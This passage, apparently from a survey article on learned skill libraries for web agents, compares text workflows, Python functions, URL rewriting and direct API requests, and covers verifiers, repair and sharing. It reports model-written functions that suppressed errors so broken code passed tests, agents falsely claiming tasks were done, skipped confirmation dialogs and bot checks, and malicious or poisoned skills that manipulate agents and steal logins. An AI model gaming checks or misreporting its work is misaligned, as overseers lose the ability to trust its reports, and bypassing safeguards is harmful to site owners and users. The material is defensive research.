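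The written guidance appears to help even when a program performs the actions. With GPT-5 in grounded mode, the agent completed 69.5% of 154 WebArena tasks with the full skills and 60.4% without the guidance for each step, a difference of 14 tasks.

Letting the agent choose the mode worked less well. Qwen3.5-122B did better in guided mode than in grounded mode, but when it had both options, it chose grounded mode 96.2% of the time. Its success rate fell below its rate in either mode alone. Developers may therefore need to test a model and set the mode themselves.

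### What the agent sees and how it recovers

The forms differ mainly in how much the agent knows about a skill's steps and when it can intervene.

| Form | What the agent sees | What it can do if a step fails | How skills combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text workflow | The written steps | Change the next action | New text repeats older steps |
| Python function | The function's inputs and documentation | Continue from the page where the function stopped | One function calls another |
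| WebXSkill, grounded | The steps and their guidance | Continue from the page where the program stopped | The agent makes several calls |
| WebXSkill, guided | The steps and their guidance | Change the next action | The agent follows one skill after another |

SkillWeaver's records include a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' argument that agents can't recover when hidden code fails midway. While practising on GitLab, the agent called its function for deleting merged branches, which opened a confirmation dialog and then stopped because two text boxes matched the function's description of the one it needed. The agent read the error message, saw the open dialog, typed "delete" in the correct box and finished the task. SkillWeaver then repaired the function.

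Recovery was relatively easy here because the error message was clear and the page showed how far the function had got. Recovery would be harder if a function changed some settings and then stopped on a page that did not display them. A list of the function's steps would at least show the agent what to check.

Text workflows can also mislead agents. On Mind2Web, agents with text workflows chose the correct page element more often than the earlier system MindAct, but scored slightly lower on the action they took on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents sometimes followed a workflow when the page required a different action. An agent can depart from a text workflow at any step, but it has to recognise when to do so.

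### How skills break when a site changes

A skill tied to one design may fail on a site that offers the same service in a different way. In WebArena's shop, Agent Skill Induction learned a function that sorts products by choosing from a dropdown menu. The function did not work on Target's website, which opens a sidebar instead. Wang and colleagues found that the agent often noticed the mismatch and rarely tried to use the function.

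In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how learned skills perform after a website changes. They had four systems learn skills on one version of GitLab, the shop software Magento and the publishing software WordPress, then altered the sites while keeping every task possible. One set of changes altered the layout and page code, another added pop-ups that blocked the controls, and a third switched the site to a different version or visual theme. The table gives average success rates across the three sites and three language models.

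| System | Original site | Altered layout and code | Blocking pop-ups | Different version or theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 50.1% | 43.4% | 22.5% | 41.3% |
| Agent Skill Induction | 53.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 41.8% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 28.8% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 43.5% | 25.5% | 41.2% |

Text workflows did not protect agents from these changes. Pop-ups cut the success rate of Agent Workflow Memory by more than half, about as much as they did for the two systems that write Python functions. Its agent could in principle have closed each pop-up and continued, but it often failed the task anyway.

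These results are only limited evidence of broken functions, because the agent rarely called functions on the original sites. It called a skill from Agent Skill Induction about once every five or six tasks, and one from WALT about once every 20 tasks. Most actions were therefore ordinary clicks and typed entries, so much of the decline must come from the agent's own difficulties with the changed pages. For the same reason, WALT's small decline on different versions and themes is weak evidence that its functions are robust.

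SkillWeaver's agent relied on its functions, calling more than one per task on average. Its success rate fell by about half on a different version or theme, yet only 2.0% of its calls there failed with an error. This may be because some functions skipped a missing control and continued, as the Cars.com function does when it can't find the price menu. The agent may also have called working functions that no longer suited the page.

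### Fixed steps in code, judgement with the agent

Lou and colleagues advise developers to put only predictable, reusable interface steps into functions and to leave decisions that depend on what the page shows to the agent. By this standard, `search` is a good candidate because it does the same thing for every query. `search_and_mark_onsale` covers a whole task, so it is useful only when a user wants exactly that combination.

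A flight-booking example from Wang and colleagues shows the reason for this advice. They turned text workflows into callable actions, one of which entered all the details of a flight in a fixed order. When a user types "New York", a booking site may list several nearby airports. The action selects one without checking the list, so it can choose the wrong airport or fail to find the one it was written to select. A developer following Lou and colleagues' advice would end the function after it types the city, let the agent choose the airport, and use another function for the remaining fields.

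Lou and colleagues base their advice partly on a comparison of whole libraries. They used a language model and rules to classify functions by complexity, and found that SkillWeaver had a much larger share of complex functions than WALT or the human-written APIs. Many of SkillWeaver's functions contained loops and conditions. A large number also went unused on WebArena, but the size of the library could also explain why. The airport example is more direct evidence, though it is only one case.

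An agent can still make mistakes in the decisions that a function leaves to it. On the recipe site Cookpad, an agent with SkillWeaver's functions had to find gluten-free chocolate chip cookies that could be made without nuts. It chose a suitable search function, which carried out its fixed steps correctly, but the agent entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" and got no recipes. Zheng and colleagues say it should have entered "chocolate chip without nuts".

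The right division also depends on the model. Lou and colleagues translated SkillWeaver's functions into text and found that GPT-5 did better with the text than with the functions, but the much weaker GPT-5-nano did not. They suggest this translation for developers who can't afford to have a strong model write the functions. A capable agent can ignore instructions that don't fit the page, but a weaker one may do better when code carries out the steps.

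## Replacing interface steps with URLs and direct requests

A function made only of predictable steps can still use the page's controls, as SkillWeaver's pill function does. Other systems try to skip the controls. WALT looks for a URL that leads to the same result. Some agents send requests directly to the site's server, using either the site's documented API or requests that a program has recorded from the site's own pages.

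### How WALT builds a function

WALT explores the site to find candidate functions, and a browser agent first demonstrates each one. For a search function, the agent should try all the filters and sort options, including ones that a single task would not need. It also records a stable way to find each element, with alternatives in case the first stops working.

A second agent turns this record into a script. Prabhu and colleagues allow it four types of step:

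- Navigation steps open an address or change part of one.
- Extraction steps read data from the page.
- Interaction steps click, type or select, using the recorded elements.
- Agentic steps give a language model a short task, such as selecting a restaurant by name.

The first pass follows fixed rules. The agent writes a navigation step if a recorded action changed the URL and an extraction step if it read data. Other actions become interaction steps if the element has a stable identifier. If it doesn't, the agent writes an agentic step when the action is essential and otherwise drops the action. The script therefore stays close to the route the browser agent took.

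In an optional second pass, the agent looks for URL parameters, the named settings in a page address, that could replace interface steps. The prompt suggests searching, filtering, sorting and moving between pages of results, because these typically use GET requests. A GET request fetches a page or data from the server, and its settings normally appear in the address. Posting a comment usually takes a POST request, which carries its content separately, so changing the URL can't replace filling in the comment form.

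WALT built nine functions for the classifieds site. The shortest were URL promotions, mostly for finding listings, while longer ones, such as those for filling in forms, consisted mainly of interface steps. Only three of the nine contained an agentic step. The agent called `search_listings` 262 times over 234 tasks, so a few short functions can account for much of a library's use.

The second agent also defines the function's inputs. For example, it lists the allowed values for a dropdown menu and makes an input required if the website does. A test run then shows whether the function works. If a URL change fails, the agent can go back to the interface steps.

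### What WALT's objective rewards

Prabhu and colleagues describe this process as minimising a sum:

FailRate(u, I) + StepCount(u) + AgenticRatio(u)

Here u is the function and I is its set of test inputs. FailRate is the share of those inputs on which the function fails, StepCount is the number of basic operations in the script, and AgenticRatio is the share of steps that need a language model. Lower values are better for all three, which favors short scripts that work on the tested inputs and use fixed steps. Fixed steps run faster and do the same thing each time.

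No term in the sum rewards staying within the interface. A function scores better on StepCount when one URL change replaces several controls, and better on AgenticRatio when it bypasses a control that a model would need to operate. It would score worse on FailRate only if the bypass made it fail a test.

If the sum were applied literally, it could also favor a script that fails more often. Suppose a search script has five interface steps, one of which needs a model, and fails 10% of its tests. It scores 0.1 + 5 + 0.2 = 5.3. A version with a single URL step that fails 30% of the tests scores 0.3 + 1 + 0 = 1.3, so it would rank higher despite failing three times as often. WALT's published algorithm, however, returns the first version that passes its tests and never computes the sum. The formula is better read as a statement of aims. The preference for URLs comes from the prompts, which tell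 the agent to skip unnecessary clicks when opening an address directly works.

### A sort function that rewrites the address

Lou and colleagues show the function that WALT wrote to sort search results. The only operation visible in it replaces two parameters in the current URL. `sOrder` sets the field to sort by, either `dt_pub_date` (the publication date) or `i_price`, and `iOrderType` sets the direction.

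Suppose the agent has searched for a blue kayak and the results page shows the newest listings first. In simplified form, its address might end like this:

`?query=blue+kayak&sOrder=dt_pub_date&iOrderType=desc`

To put the cheapest kayak first, the agent calls the function with `i_price` and an ascending order. The function leaves the search terms alone, changes the two sort settings and opens the new address:

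`?query=blue+kayak&sOrder=i_price&iOrderType=asc`

The server returns the sorted page without the agent using the sort menu. On many sites, the menu only opens a URL of this kind, so the server receives the same request either way. The function may also offer more options than the menu, since two fields and two directions make four possible orders. If the menu listed only "newest first" for dates, the function could still request the oldest first.

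The sort function starts from the current address, so it doesn't depend on where the site is running. Some of WALT's other functions contained hard-coded URLs, which Lou and colleagues had to correct in the released library before they could reproduce the original results. The agent must already be on a results page to use the sort function, since sort settings would probably have no effect on the home page. The list of allowed values prevents the agent from misspelling a field, but the agent can't tell from it whether the site has renamed `sOrder`.

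### Documented server APIs

Before WALT, Song and colleagues had given agents documentation for the server APIs of the WebArena sites. They manually collected official documentation for GitLab, the map and the two shopping sites. The forum had no documentation, so GPT-4o wrote some from the site's code. For the map and the forum, which have few endpoints, the agent received all the documentation at once. For the larger sites, it received a list with a short description of each endpoint and looked up details for the ones it needed.

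Song and colleagues' three agents all used GPT-4o. The hybrid agent had both the browser and the APIs. It could choose between code and browser actions at every step, and it used both in about 80% of tasks.

| WebArena tasks | Browsing only | APIs only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shopping | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
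| Forum | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks across several sites | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

On GitLab, the map and the shop, adding the browser to the APIs made almost no difference. The browser added 21 points in shop administration and 33 on the forum, where the APIs lacked functions that the tasks needed. One administration task was to delete all negative reviews of a product. No endpoint could do this, and the browsing agent needed too many steps. The hybrid agent used the API to find the product's page, then read and deleted the reviews in the browser.

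Missing endpoints were also the main problem for the agent that used only APIs. Song and colleagues judged that half of a sample of 100 tasks were impossible with the APIs alone. The agent solved 33 of the other 50, using 2.1 API calls on average. Incorrect calls caused 11 failures and misunderstood instructions caused 6.

The forum scores depend partly on endpoints that Song and colleagues built. The forum had 18 endpoints, and they added 13 more, including one for voting on posts, to bring it closer to the real Reddit. This raised the API-only agent's success rate there from 9.4% to 18.9%. They say they chose the additions without looking at the test tasks.

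The hybrid agent could use both the browser and APIs, but it did not always choose well between them. When asked for the email address of a project's most frequent contributor, it tried to count commits in the browser and ran out of steps, though one API call would have returned the answer. Reading the API documentation was also expensive. An average task cost $1.40 for the hybrid agent and $1.20 for the API-only agent, compared with $0.10 for the browsing agent.

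These results come from a time when models were poor at using web pages. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), newer agents' GUI and text API scores were within four percentage points of each other in each of four competitions, and the GUI scores were higher in two. However, both interfaces in that comparison offered the same operations. GitLab's API could return a whole list of commits at once, so part of the older gap came from the API's capabilities rather than the model's skill at clicking. This may be why the hybrid agent's APIs still helped every model in Lou and colleagues' 2026 retest, which found mixed results for WALT's functions.

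More recent work also has agents write a whole program before they act. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that searches a catalogue of trusted website APIs, inspects the operations it needs and combines them into a program. It also writes a test file that imitates the site's replies, including expected errors. These tests can catch mistakes in the program before it changes anything on the site, but not wrong assumptions about how the site behaves, because the imitated replies would be based on the same assumptions.

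### Learning requests from network traffic

If a site has no published API, a program can record the requests that the site's pages send to the server. The program matches each request to an action and replaces the specific values with variables so that it can send similar requests later.

*APISENSOR* (2026), which describes a system for finding endpoints in traffic logs, calls such undocumented operations shadow APIs. In its case study of Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, the traffic revealed working endpoints that the documentation omitted or described only indirectly, including one for dataset metadata and one for managing an application's API keys. An agent that relies on documentation can therefore miss functions even in an actively maintained public project. The endpoint for API keys also shows that recorded routes can lead to sensitive operations.

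Unbrowse, the system that Tham and colleagues describe, turns this kind of recording into a skill library:

1. While an agent browses, Unbrowse records the network traffic.
2. It filters out advertising, analytics and static files. Replies in data formats such as JSON suggest a useful endpoint, as do requests that submit or change data.
3. It extracts each endpoint's inputs, the structure of its replies and the type of login it requires.
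4. It packages these as a skill with written documentation and code for sending the request. Login details stay in encrypted storage on the user's machine.
5. It publishes the skill, without the login details, to a shared library that other agents can search for a small fee.

For a new request, Unbrowse first checks the skills it has used recently, then the shared library. If neither has a match, or if a stored skill fails, it opens a browser and learns the route.

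This first attempt is slow, averaging 12.4 seconds to learn a route and run it on 20 websites that were new to the library. Unbrowse could publish a skill for 18 of them. On the other two, it found no identifiable endpoints and read the answer from the page's HTML. Compared with browser automation in the main test, a new route therefore takes about 9 seconds longer the first time and saves about 2.5 seconds on each later use. It makes up the extra time after roughly four uses, in line with Tham and colleagues' estimate of three to five.

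The main test, which covered 94 sites, measured only speed. Tham and colleagues compared stored requests with browser scripts that were already set up to extract the required data. They excluded tasks where the two did not give equivalent answers, so the results don't include a success rate. The test also didn't include a web agent that decides what to click. Such an agent would probably take longer than the scripts, but it could handle tasks for which nobody has stored a request.

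Browser Use plans something similar. Zunic, the company's co-founder, writes in *Web Agents That Actually Learn* that its current skills mostly teach agents how to operate the interface, and that "HTTP-level skills" are planned next. An agent would observe the traffic during a task and save the underlying request so that the next agent could skip the interface. Zunic gives no results for this plan.

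*Back to Basics* (2026) also records every request that an action triggers on its training sites, along with the server's reply, to document what each action did. But its agents still have to use the page's controls, because it removes actions that bypass the page, including running JavaScript and uploading files directly.

### Skipping the page's checks and feedback

The less of the page an agent uses, the fewer of its safeguards apply. The table compares the three routes.

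| Route | What the agent skips | What can break the route |
|---|---|---|
| Changed URL | Search and sort controls, and any checks built into them | Renamed parameters, a different version of the page, CAPTCHAs |
| Documented server API | The page's form checks, confirmation dialogs and visible result | Missing endpoints, expired login tokens, changes to the API |
| Recorded request | The same checks, dialogs and visible result, without documentation to replace them | Expired tokens, unannounced changes, bot detection |

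Web forms often check entries before sending them, and may reject an incomplete address or a minimum price above the maximum. A direct request skips these checks. A well-built server repeats them and returns an error, but a poorly built one may accept the bad value. WALT recreates some of this protection with required inputs and lists of allowed values. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that these lists can miss rare values, so a function might reject something that the site would accept.

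Confirmation steps matter most for actions that are hard to undo. SkillWeaver's function for deleting GitLab branches fills in the confirmation automatically, but the dialog still opens, and the agent sees it if the function stops there. A direct request could delete the branches without opening the dialog. Searches and sorting, which are WALT's main uses of URL promotion, usually don't need confirmation.

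The agent may also lose visible evidence of what happened. In the impersonation task described earlier, an agent looking at the page could have seen that the switch to another user had failed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* notes that one look at a page can reveal a state that would otherwise take several requests to work out. Some interfaces, such as drag-and-drop workflow editors, are also hard to replace. Even so, the agent that sent direct requests matched the web agent in most categories and used fewer tokens in nearly all of them.

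Changing the URL loses the least feedback because the agent still lands on an ordinary page it can read. An agent that sends a direct request can recover some of the lost feedback by opening the relevant page afterwards. This extra step reduces the time saved, but it would have revealed that the impersonation had failed.

### Expired tokens, changed endpoints and bot detection

A recorded request often contains a token that proves the user has logged in. When the token expires, the agent has to log in again, which may require a person if the site uses a second authentication step. Many sites also put a hidden token in each form to prevent other sites from submitting the form on the user's behalf. A program that replays a request with an old form token is likely to get an error, whereas an agent using the page would get a new token automatically.

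Endpoints can change too. The owner of a published API has reason to warn outside developers before changing it, but an undocumented endpoint serves only the site's own pages, so the owner can change both without notice. Unbrowse tries to detect such changes by running stored GET requests every six hours and comparing the replies with the expected structure. It doesn't check other requests, including the riskiest ones, because repeating a purchase or a deletion would cause harm.

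URL promotion has a similar weakness. Prabhu and colleagues note that some sites experiment by showing visitors different versions of a page, and that CAPTCHAs and other defences against automation can block the method entirely. The version of their paper published in 2026 adds a test on 139 live websites, where WALT found 252 functions, fewer than two per site, compared with about eight on WebArena. Defences against automation or less exploration of each site may explain part of the difference.

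*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a system that websites can use to identify web agents from the timing of their requests, how they set up encrypted connections, the technical details in their HTTP requests, and their behaviour on the page, such as mouse movements and scrolling. The system needs no special software on the visitor's computer. A program that sends direct requests produces no mouse movements, which may make it easier to spot.

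Bot detection reduced Unbrowse's speed advantage. Of the 94 sites in its test, 61 had no significant detection, 24 limited the rate of requests, and 9 used Cloudflare or a similar protective service. Stored requests were typically 6.8 times as fast as browser automation on unprotected sites, but only 2.1 times as fast on heavily protected ones. Tham and colleagues did not test sites that block all traffic from outside a browser, and expect stored requests to fail completely there.

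## Testing, storing and repairing skills

An agent usually writes a function from one run that appeared successful, so the function may work only with that run's inputs. The run may also have failed without the agent detecting it. SkillWeaver, Agent Skill Induction and WALT therefore test each new function before adding it to the library. All three rely on a verifier, a model or program that decides whether an attempt or skill succeeded.

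### Testing a new function

SkillWeaver first has a language model judge the practice run using the task, the log of actions and a screenshot of the final page. If the model accepts the run, SkillWeaver writes the function and scans its code for mistakes.

SkillWeaver then runs the function, using a language model to make up any inputs it needs. The function counts as verified if it finishes without raising an exception, an error that normally stops a Python program. Zheng and colleagues found that some broken functions passed because they suppressed these errors. One was meant to update a product's stock level in the shop's administration pages, but it couldn't find the controls it needed. The model added conditions that prevented the missing controls from raising an error, but didn't fix the cause. If the "Save" button is missing, for example, the function prints a message and ends normally,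 so it can pass the test without changing the stock level.

Made-up inputs can also make a test uninformative. To test a function that adds a collaborator to a GitLab project, the agent needed a real user's email address. It had no list of users, so it couldn't confirm that the function worked. The shop's discount function did enter the library, but its usage log records only a code that the shop rejected. That run showed the function could fill in the form, but not that a valid code would reduce the price.

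Agent Skill Induction avoids made-up inputs by testing functions on the task they came from. In the earlier example, an agent opened a store's reviews, searched for "satisfied" and answered "2". The test works as follows:

1. A model rewrites the recorded actions as calls to the new functions, `open_marketing_reviews` and `search_reviews`.
2. The system deletes all primitive actions after the last function call, including the one that sends the answer "2". If that action stayed in, the test would produce the right answer even with two broken functions.
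3. The agent starts the task again, runs the rewritten actions and completes the rest itself.
4. The functions it called enter the library if a model judges the task solved, the run used at least one new function, and every function call changed the page.

On the WebArena shop, functions passed this test in only 15.6% of turns. Agent Workflow Memory, which can't run its text workflows, added new ones in 31.4%. To see whether testing helped, Wang and colleagues translated the tested functions into text, so that the agent read them as it would untested workflows. The agent completed 39.0% of the shop's tasks with the tested skills and 32.6% with the untested ones, a difference of 12 tasks. In their main results, Agent Workflow Memory completed 34.8% on the same site, which would reduce the difference to eight tasks. Testing probably helped, but some of the gap may come from how the model wrote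 the two sets of skills.

The test can also miss faulty functions. The same model judges the original attempt and the repeat, so if it wrongly accepted the first, it may well make the same mistake again. The function also runs on only one task, so the test can't show whether it works with other inputs.

To test a function, WALT has a new browser agent run it from start to finish on test inputs taken from WALT's demonstration of it. If a test fails, WALT records the type of fault, such as an element it couldn't find, a missing menu option, a timeout or a changed URL that gives the wrong result. It uses this record to revise the script, the way it finds elements or the list of allowed inputs. If no version passes within a fixed number of attempts, WALT drops the function. Prabhu and colleagues report that most functions passed on the first attempt.

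Checking the result matters most for URL promotion, because a wrong parameter may leave the listings in their old order. A function with this fault would pass SkillWeaver's test because it raises no exception. WALT could catch the mistake, but only if the agent running the test noticed that the order had not changed.

### How lenient verifiers let faulty skills in

Suppose an agent writes 100 functions, of which 60 are sound and 40 are faulty. The verifier passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones. The library then receives 54 sound functions and 12 faulty ones, so 12 of its 66 functions, or about 18%, are faulty. In general, if p is the share of candidates that are sound, a the share of sound candidates that pass and b the share of faulty candidates that pass, then

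faulty share of the library = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The table shows how this share changes when the verifier still passes 90% of sound functions.

| Sound candidates | Faulty candidates that pass | Faulty share of the library |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 7% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 50% | 27% |
| 30% | 30% | 44% |

Recognising more of the sound functions barely lowers the share of passed functions that are faulty. If the verifier in the original example passed all 60 sound functions, that share would fall only from 18% to 17%. The verifier has to get better at rejecting faulty functions, and language models are often poor at this.

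In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested models from more than 13 families as verifiers of web, desktop and robot tasks. The models had a strong tendency to judge failed attempts successful, which the researchers call agreement bias. In the worst cases, the models caught only half of the failures, though a verifier could recognise more than 90% of the successes. These rates are close to those in the table's third row, but they describe verdicts on attempts, not on stored functions. The bias was worse when the verifier had to choose between success and failure, as it does in SkillWeaver and Agent Skill Induction. Majority voting among several answers did little to correct it.

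One reason may be that verifiers rely on superficial signs of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that said they had completed a task when they hadn't. In simulated customer service, model judges appeared to accept confident closing messages without checking whether anything had changed.

Agents that test their own skills can have much higher error rates than the 18% in the example. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own tests from documentation and other public sources. Its tests passed 58 of 84 cases, but hidden reference tests gave no credit to 25 of those 58, or about 43%. The tasks were not specific to websites, so this figure doesn't describe SkillWeaver or WALT. The agent still did better with its skills than without them, which shows that a system can work with a very lenient verifier.

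Repeated attempts can make a faulty function more likely to pass its tests. If it has a 30% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, it has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of passing at least once in four. Real attempts are not independent, and the agent may fix the fault between them. But Yan and colleagues found that their agent scored lower on a test of social reasoning with up to ten rounds of revision (78.0%) than with up to three (82.7%). They attribute the drop to overfitting to the agent's own tests. A limit on attempts, like WALT's, saves computation and gives faulty functions fewer chances to pass by luck.

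Andrade and colleagues reduced agreement bias by splitting the evaluation into two steps. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt should involve. It then judges the actual attempt against this description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points.

Another solution is to check the result with code. In *OpenComputer* (2026), code that read an application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model judge. An agent exploring someone else's website usually can't read its database, but it can often check the result on another page. For example, after running the stock function, it could reopen the product's page and read the quantity, which would have exposed the missing "Save" button.

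Human verdicts can be wrong too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 attempts that people had labelled as successes in a dataset of web agent runs, and found that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

### Why one wrong verdict affects many tasks

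A verifier's mistake in an ordinary test makes one score wrong, but if the verifier accepts a faulty function, every later call can repeat the fault. For example, a fault in WALT's heavily used `search_listings` function could have affected much of the classifieds test.

The more skills a task needs, the more likely it is to use a faulty one. If 18% of a library is faulty and a task uses three skills chosen at random, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.82³, or about 45%. Agents don't choose skills at random, though, and a fault may affect only certain inputs. A function also inherits the faults of any function it calls, as with SkillWeaver's function for closing overlays.

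Incorrect records can make a fault harder to find. SkillWeaver shows the agent each function's usage log, and the log for the stock function lists two successful updates. If the verifier was wrong about those runs, the log is false evidence that the function works.

### Finding the right skill

Before each task, SkillWeaver filters its stored functions by relevance and preconditions so that the agent can find the useful ones. To judge relevance, a language model breaks the task into steps and decides whether each function could help.

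The agent can still overlook a function with a misleading name. On Cookpad, it had to save a hamburger recipe but didn't call `search_recipes_by_cuisine_type`, which would have found one. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the agent, but the name may have contributed, since a hamburger is not a cuisine. The documentation also gives examples such as "Italian" and "Korean". The function just types its input into the site's general search box, and `search_recipes_by_ingredients` does almost the same. A single function called `search_recipes` would have covered both uses and been easier to choose.

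WebXSkill selects skills by page instead of by task. It groups them under address patterns such as `shopping/catalogsearch/*`, where the asterisk stands for any ending. Wang and colleagues call this grouping a skill graph. When the agent opens a page, WebXSkill finds the groups that match the address, removes skills that need elements missing from the page, and offers up to 20 of the rest. For example, it doesn't offer a checkout skill on a search page.

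Checking for elements can also hide some outdated skills, because a skill won't appear if its button has gone. But the check won't catch a button that is still there and now does something different. Relying on address patterns could also make working skills impossible to find if a site renames its addresses. For unfamiliar sites, WebXSkill instead looks for skills whose descriptions are similar to the current task and page.

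### AutoTailor's selection of functions

As a library grows, it accumulates near-duplicates and functions that nobody needs. Cao, Szekeres and Faisal (2026), in *AutoTailor*, describe a system that tries to keep only the useful ones. They started with 1,283 functions generated from recorded runs on WebArena's forum and reduced them in three stages:

1. **Quality.** A model rates whether each function performs one complete task that a user might want. The system removes functions that do too little or too much, then looks for duplicates. It compares the functions' descriptions numerically, and a model checks the closest pairs. This left 215 functions.
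2. **Likely use.** A model rates how often people would want each function, from 1 to 5. The system keeps those rated 4 or 5. If this would remove an entire group of related functions, it keeps the best one as long as it scores at least 3. This left 87 functions.
3. **Actual use.** The system records which tasks the functions fail to cover and looks among the 215 for ones that could fill recurring gaps. It also removes functions that have gone unused for 50 tasks. This left 33 functions.

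Cao and colleagues tested each set on the forum's 106 tasks, with and without a second agent that could operate the browser when the functions were not enough.

| Functions available | Success with browser agent | Success with functions alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | Not applicable |
| All 1,283 | 88.0% | 60.4% |
| 215 | 83.5% | 59.9% |
| 87 | 87.3% | 50.2% |
| 33 | 90.6% | 60.1% |

The set of 33 functions gave the best result and cut the average time per task from 103 seconds with the browser agent alone to 72. However, Cao and colleagues chose these functions by running the system on the same 106 tasks they later used to test them, so the gain of 3.1 points, or about three tasks, may not carry over to new tasks. The set of 87 is a fairer guide because the system selected it before any results on the tasks were available. With that set, the agent was faster than the browser agent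 alone but no more successful.

The results for functions alone show that predicted popularity is a poor basis for removing functions. Cutting the library from 1,283 functions to 215 hardly changed the success rate, so most of what the first stage removed was redundant. The further cut to 87 lowered it by almost ten points, because some functions that a model rated as unpopular were necessary for particular tasks.

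AutoTailor also doesn't verify that its functions work. Cao and colleagues leave this to future work, noting that a small library would be easier to inspect. Their removal rule applies only to functions the agent has never called, so a function that has been called once is kept even if it didn't work. If a faulty function causes a task to fail, the system may add an alternative without removing the faulty one.

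### Repairing skills when a site changes

Software engineers have long had similar problems with recorded tests of websites. Citing earlier studies, Chen and colleagues note that these tests usually break because page elements or the page structure have changed, not because a site has removed the function being tested. Many broken skills should likewise need only a new way to find a button.

WALT stores backup selectors, which are alternative ways to find each element, so its scripts can still work after small changes to a page. But WALT records all of these selectors on the same version of the page, so a major redesign could break them all at once. If the whole script fails, WALT gives the task to a new agent, which works out how to finish it on the current page.

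A fresh agent takes over only when WALT detects that a function has failed. This can save the task but doesn't repair the function, so the next call is likely to fail in the same way. Prabhu and colleagues leave repairs during use to future work. WALT may not detect the failure if a changed URL opens an unsorted list.

*DRIVE* (2026) describes a web agent that repairs its skill library. It records what happens each time it calls a skill, and after a failure it changes the selector that caused the problem. If the skill keeps failing after several repairs, the agent deletes it. However, it doesn't rewrite a rule in its written advice after a single failure. This makes sense because a missing button is clear evidence of a broken selector, but a task can fail for many reasons even if the advice was good.

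Repairs of this kind depend on visible failures. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which studies skills for working with software projects, points out that an outdated skill may produce no error. SkillGuard, the system in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), looks for problems before a skill fails. It extracts the assumptions in a skill's documentation and checks them against current conditions. For the Drugs.com function, such a check could test whether the pill-identification page still has a link named "Agree and Continue". A missing link would show which step to repair.

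Developers could also rerun a function's original tests at regular intervals, much as Unbrowse does with its stored GET requests. WALT already stores test inputs with each function, so this would be easy for functions that search or sort. Functions that post or change content would need a test account or a copy of the site.

Some failures can be handled without repairing the skill. A pop-up can block a working function, and nobody can predict every pop-up when writing the script. Chen and colleagues therefore propose leaving the library unchanged and improving how the agent chooses its next action. Their method lists possible skills and primitive actions, checks which ones the current page allows, and has a language model rank them. The agent could then close the pop-up before calling the function.

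There is little evidence so far on how much repairing skills improves success rates. Wang and colleagues took the skills that Agent Skill Induction had learned on WebArena and tried them on ten tasks each on Target, Reddit and Google Maps. When they then let the agent revise its skills or learn new ones as it worked, success rates stayed at 90.0%, 76.7% and 93.3%, although the agent needed slightly fewer steps. The agent could already complete most of these tasks and tended to avoid functions that didn't fit the new site, so there was little for repairs to improve. A redesign that broke frequently used functions would be a better test.

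### Sharing skills between users

Sharing a library saves other users the work of exploring a site, and agents that run on different models can use the same functions. It also spreads faults, since a broken function in a public library can affect everyone who installs it.

A shared skill can also reveal personal information. SkillWeaver's usage logs contain details of particular runs, such as the order number from its checkout test. Another function's documentation includes the path of a GitLab project, which begins with a username. These details came from test sites, but on live sites they could identify a customer or a private project. Removing passwords and login tokens, as Unbrowse does before publishing a skill, would leave these details in place. Replacing the values from each run with invented examples before sharing the log would be safer.

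Some people publish harmful skills deliberately. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) identifies 632 vulnerabilities in 157 malicious skills for AI agents. The most common types involved running scripts from remote servers, manipulating the agent's behaviour and stealing login details. About 84% of the vulnerabilities were in the written instructions, so a program that scans only the code would miss most of them. The study covered general-purpose skills rather than libraries made by web agents, but text workflows and WebXSkill's written guidance also contain instructions that an agent may follow.

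Executable web skills carry a further risk because they run in a browser where the user may be logged in. SkillWeaver's agent doesn't see a function's code, so it couldn't tell if a function described as a product search also changed the delivery address. Prabhu and colleagues argue that stored functions can make agents easier to monitor, since each comes with a defined purpose, examples and test records. This helps only if someone other than the publisher inspects the code or repeats the tests, because the publisher's own tests might confirm that the search works without revealing the change of address.

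Popularity is not a reliable sign of safety either. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes campaigns in which automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and gave them good reviews. One of these skills reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it was malicious. Attackers can also take over a trusted skill and send harmful code to existing users as an update. Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete copies already installed.

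Such attacks have already reached users. A fake skill for the AI agent OpenClaw, called "DeepSeek-Claw", tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June 2026 summary of the case by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions.

An attacker may not need to publish a skill. *SkillPoison* (2026) studies how harmful advice can enter a library through an agent's normal learning from experience, without anyone writing or editing the resulting skill. Checking who published a skill wouldn't prevent this, because the publisher could be an honest user whose agent had learned something harmful.

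## How much learned skills help

Exploring a site, testing functions and repairing them all use computation, so a skill library is only worthwhile if it helps the agent complete more tasks or use less computation on each one. The papers that introduced SkillWeaver, Agent Skill Induction, WALT and WebXSkill all report higher success rates with skills. Two studies from 2026 found less benefit. In one, functions written by language models helped a weak model but did little for a strong one. In the other, agents without skills did at least as well as agents with them when they could use a similar number of tokens on extra steps.

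### Gains in the original papers

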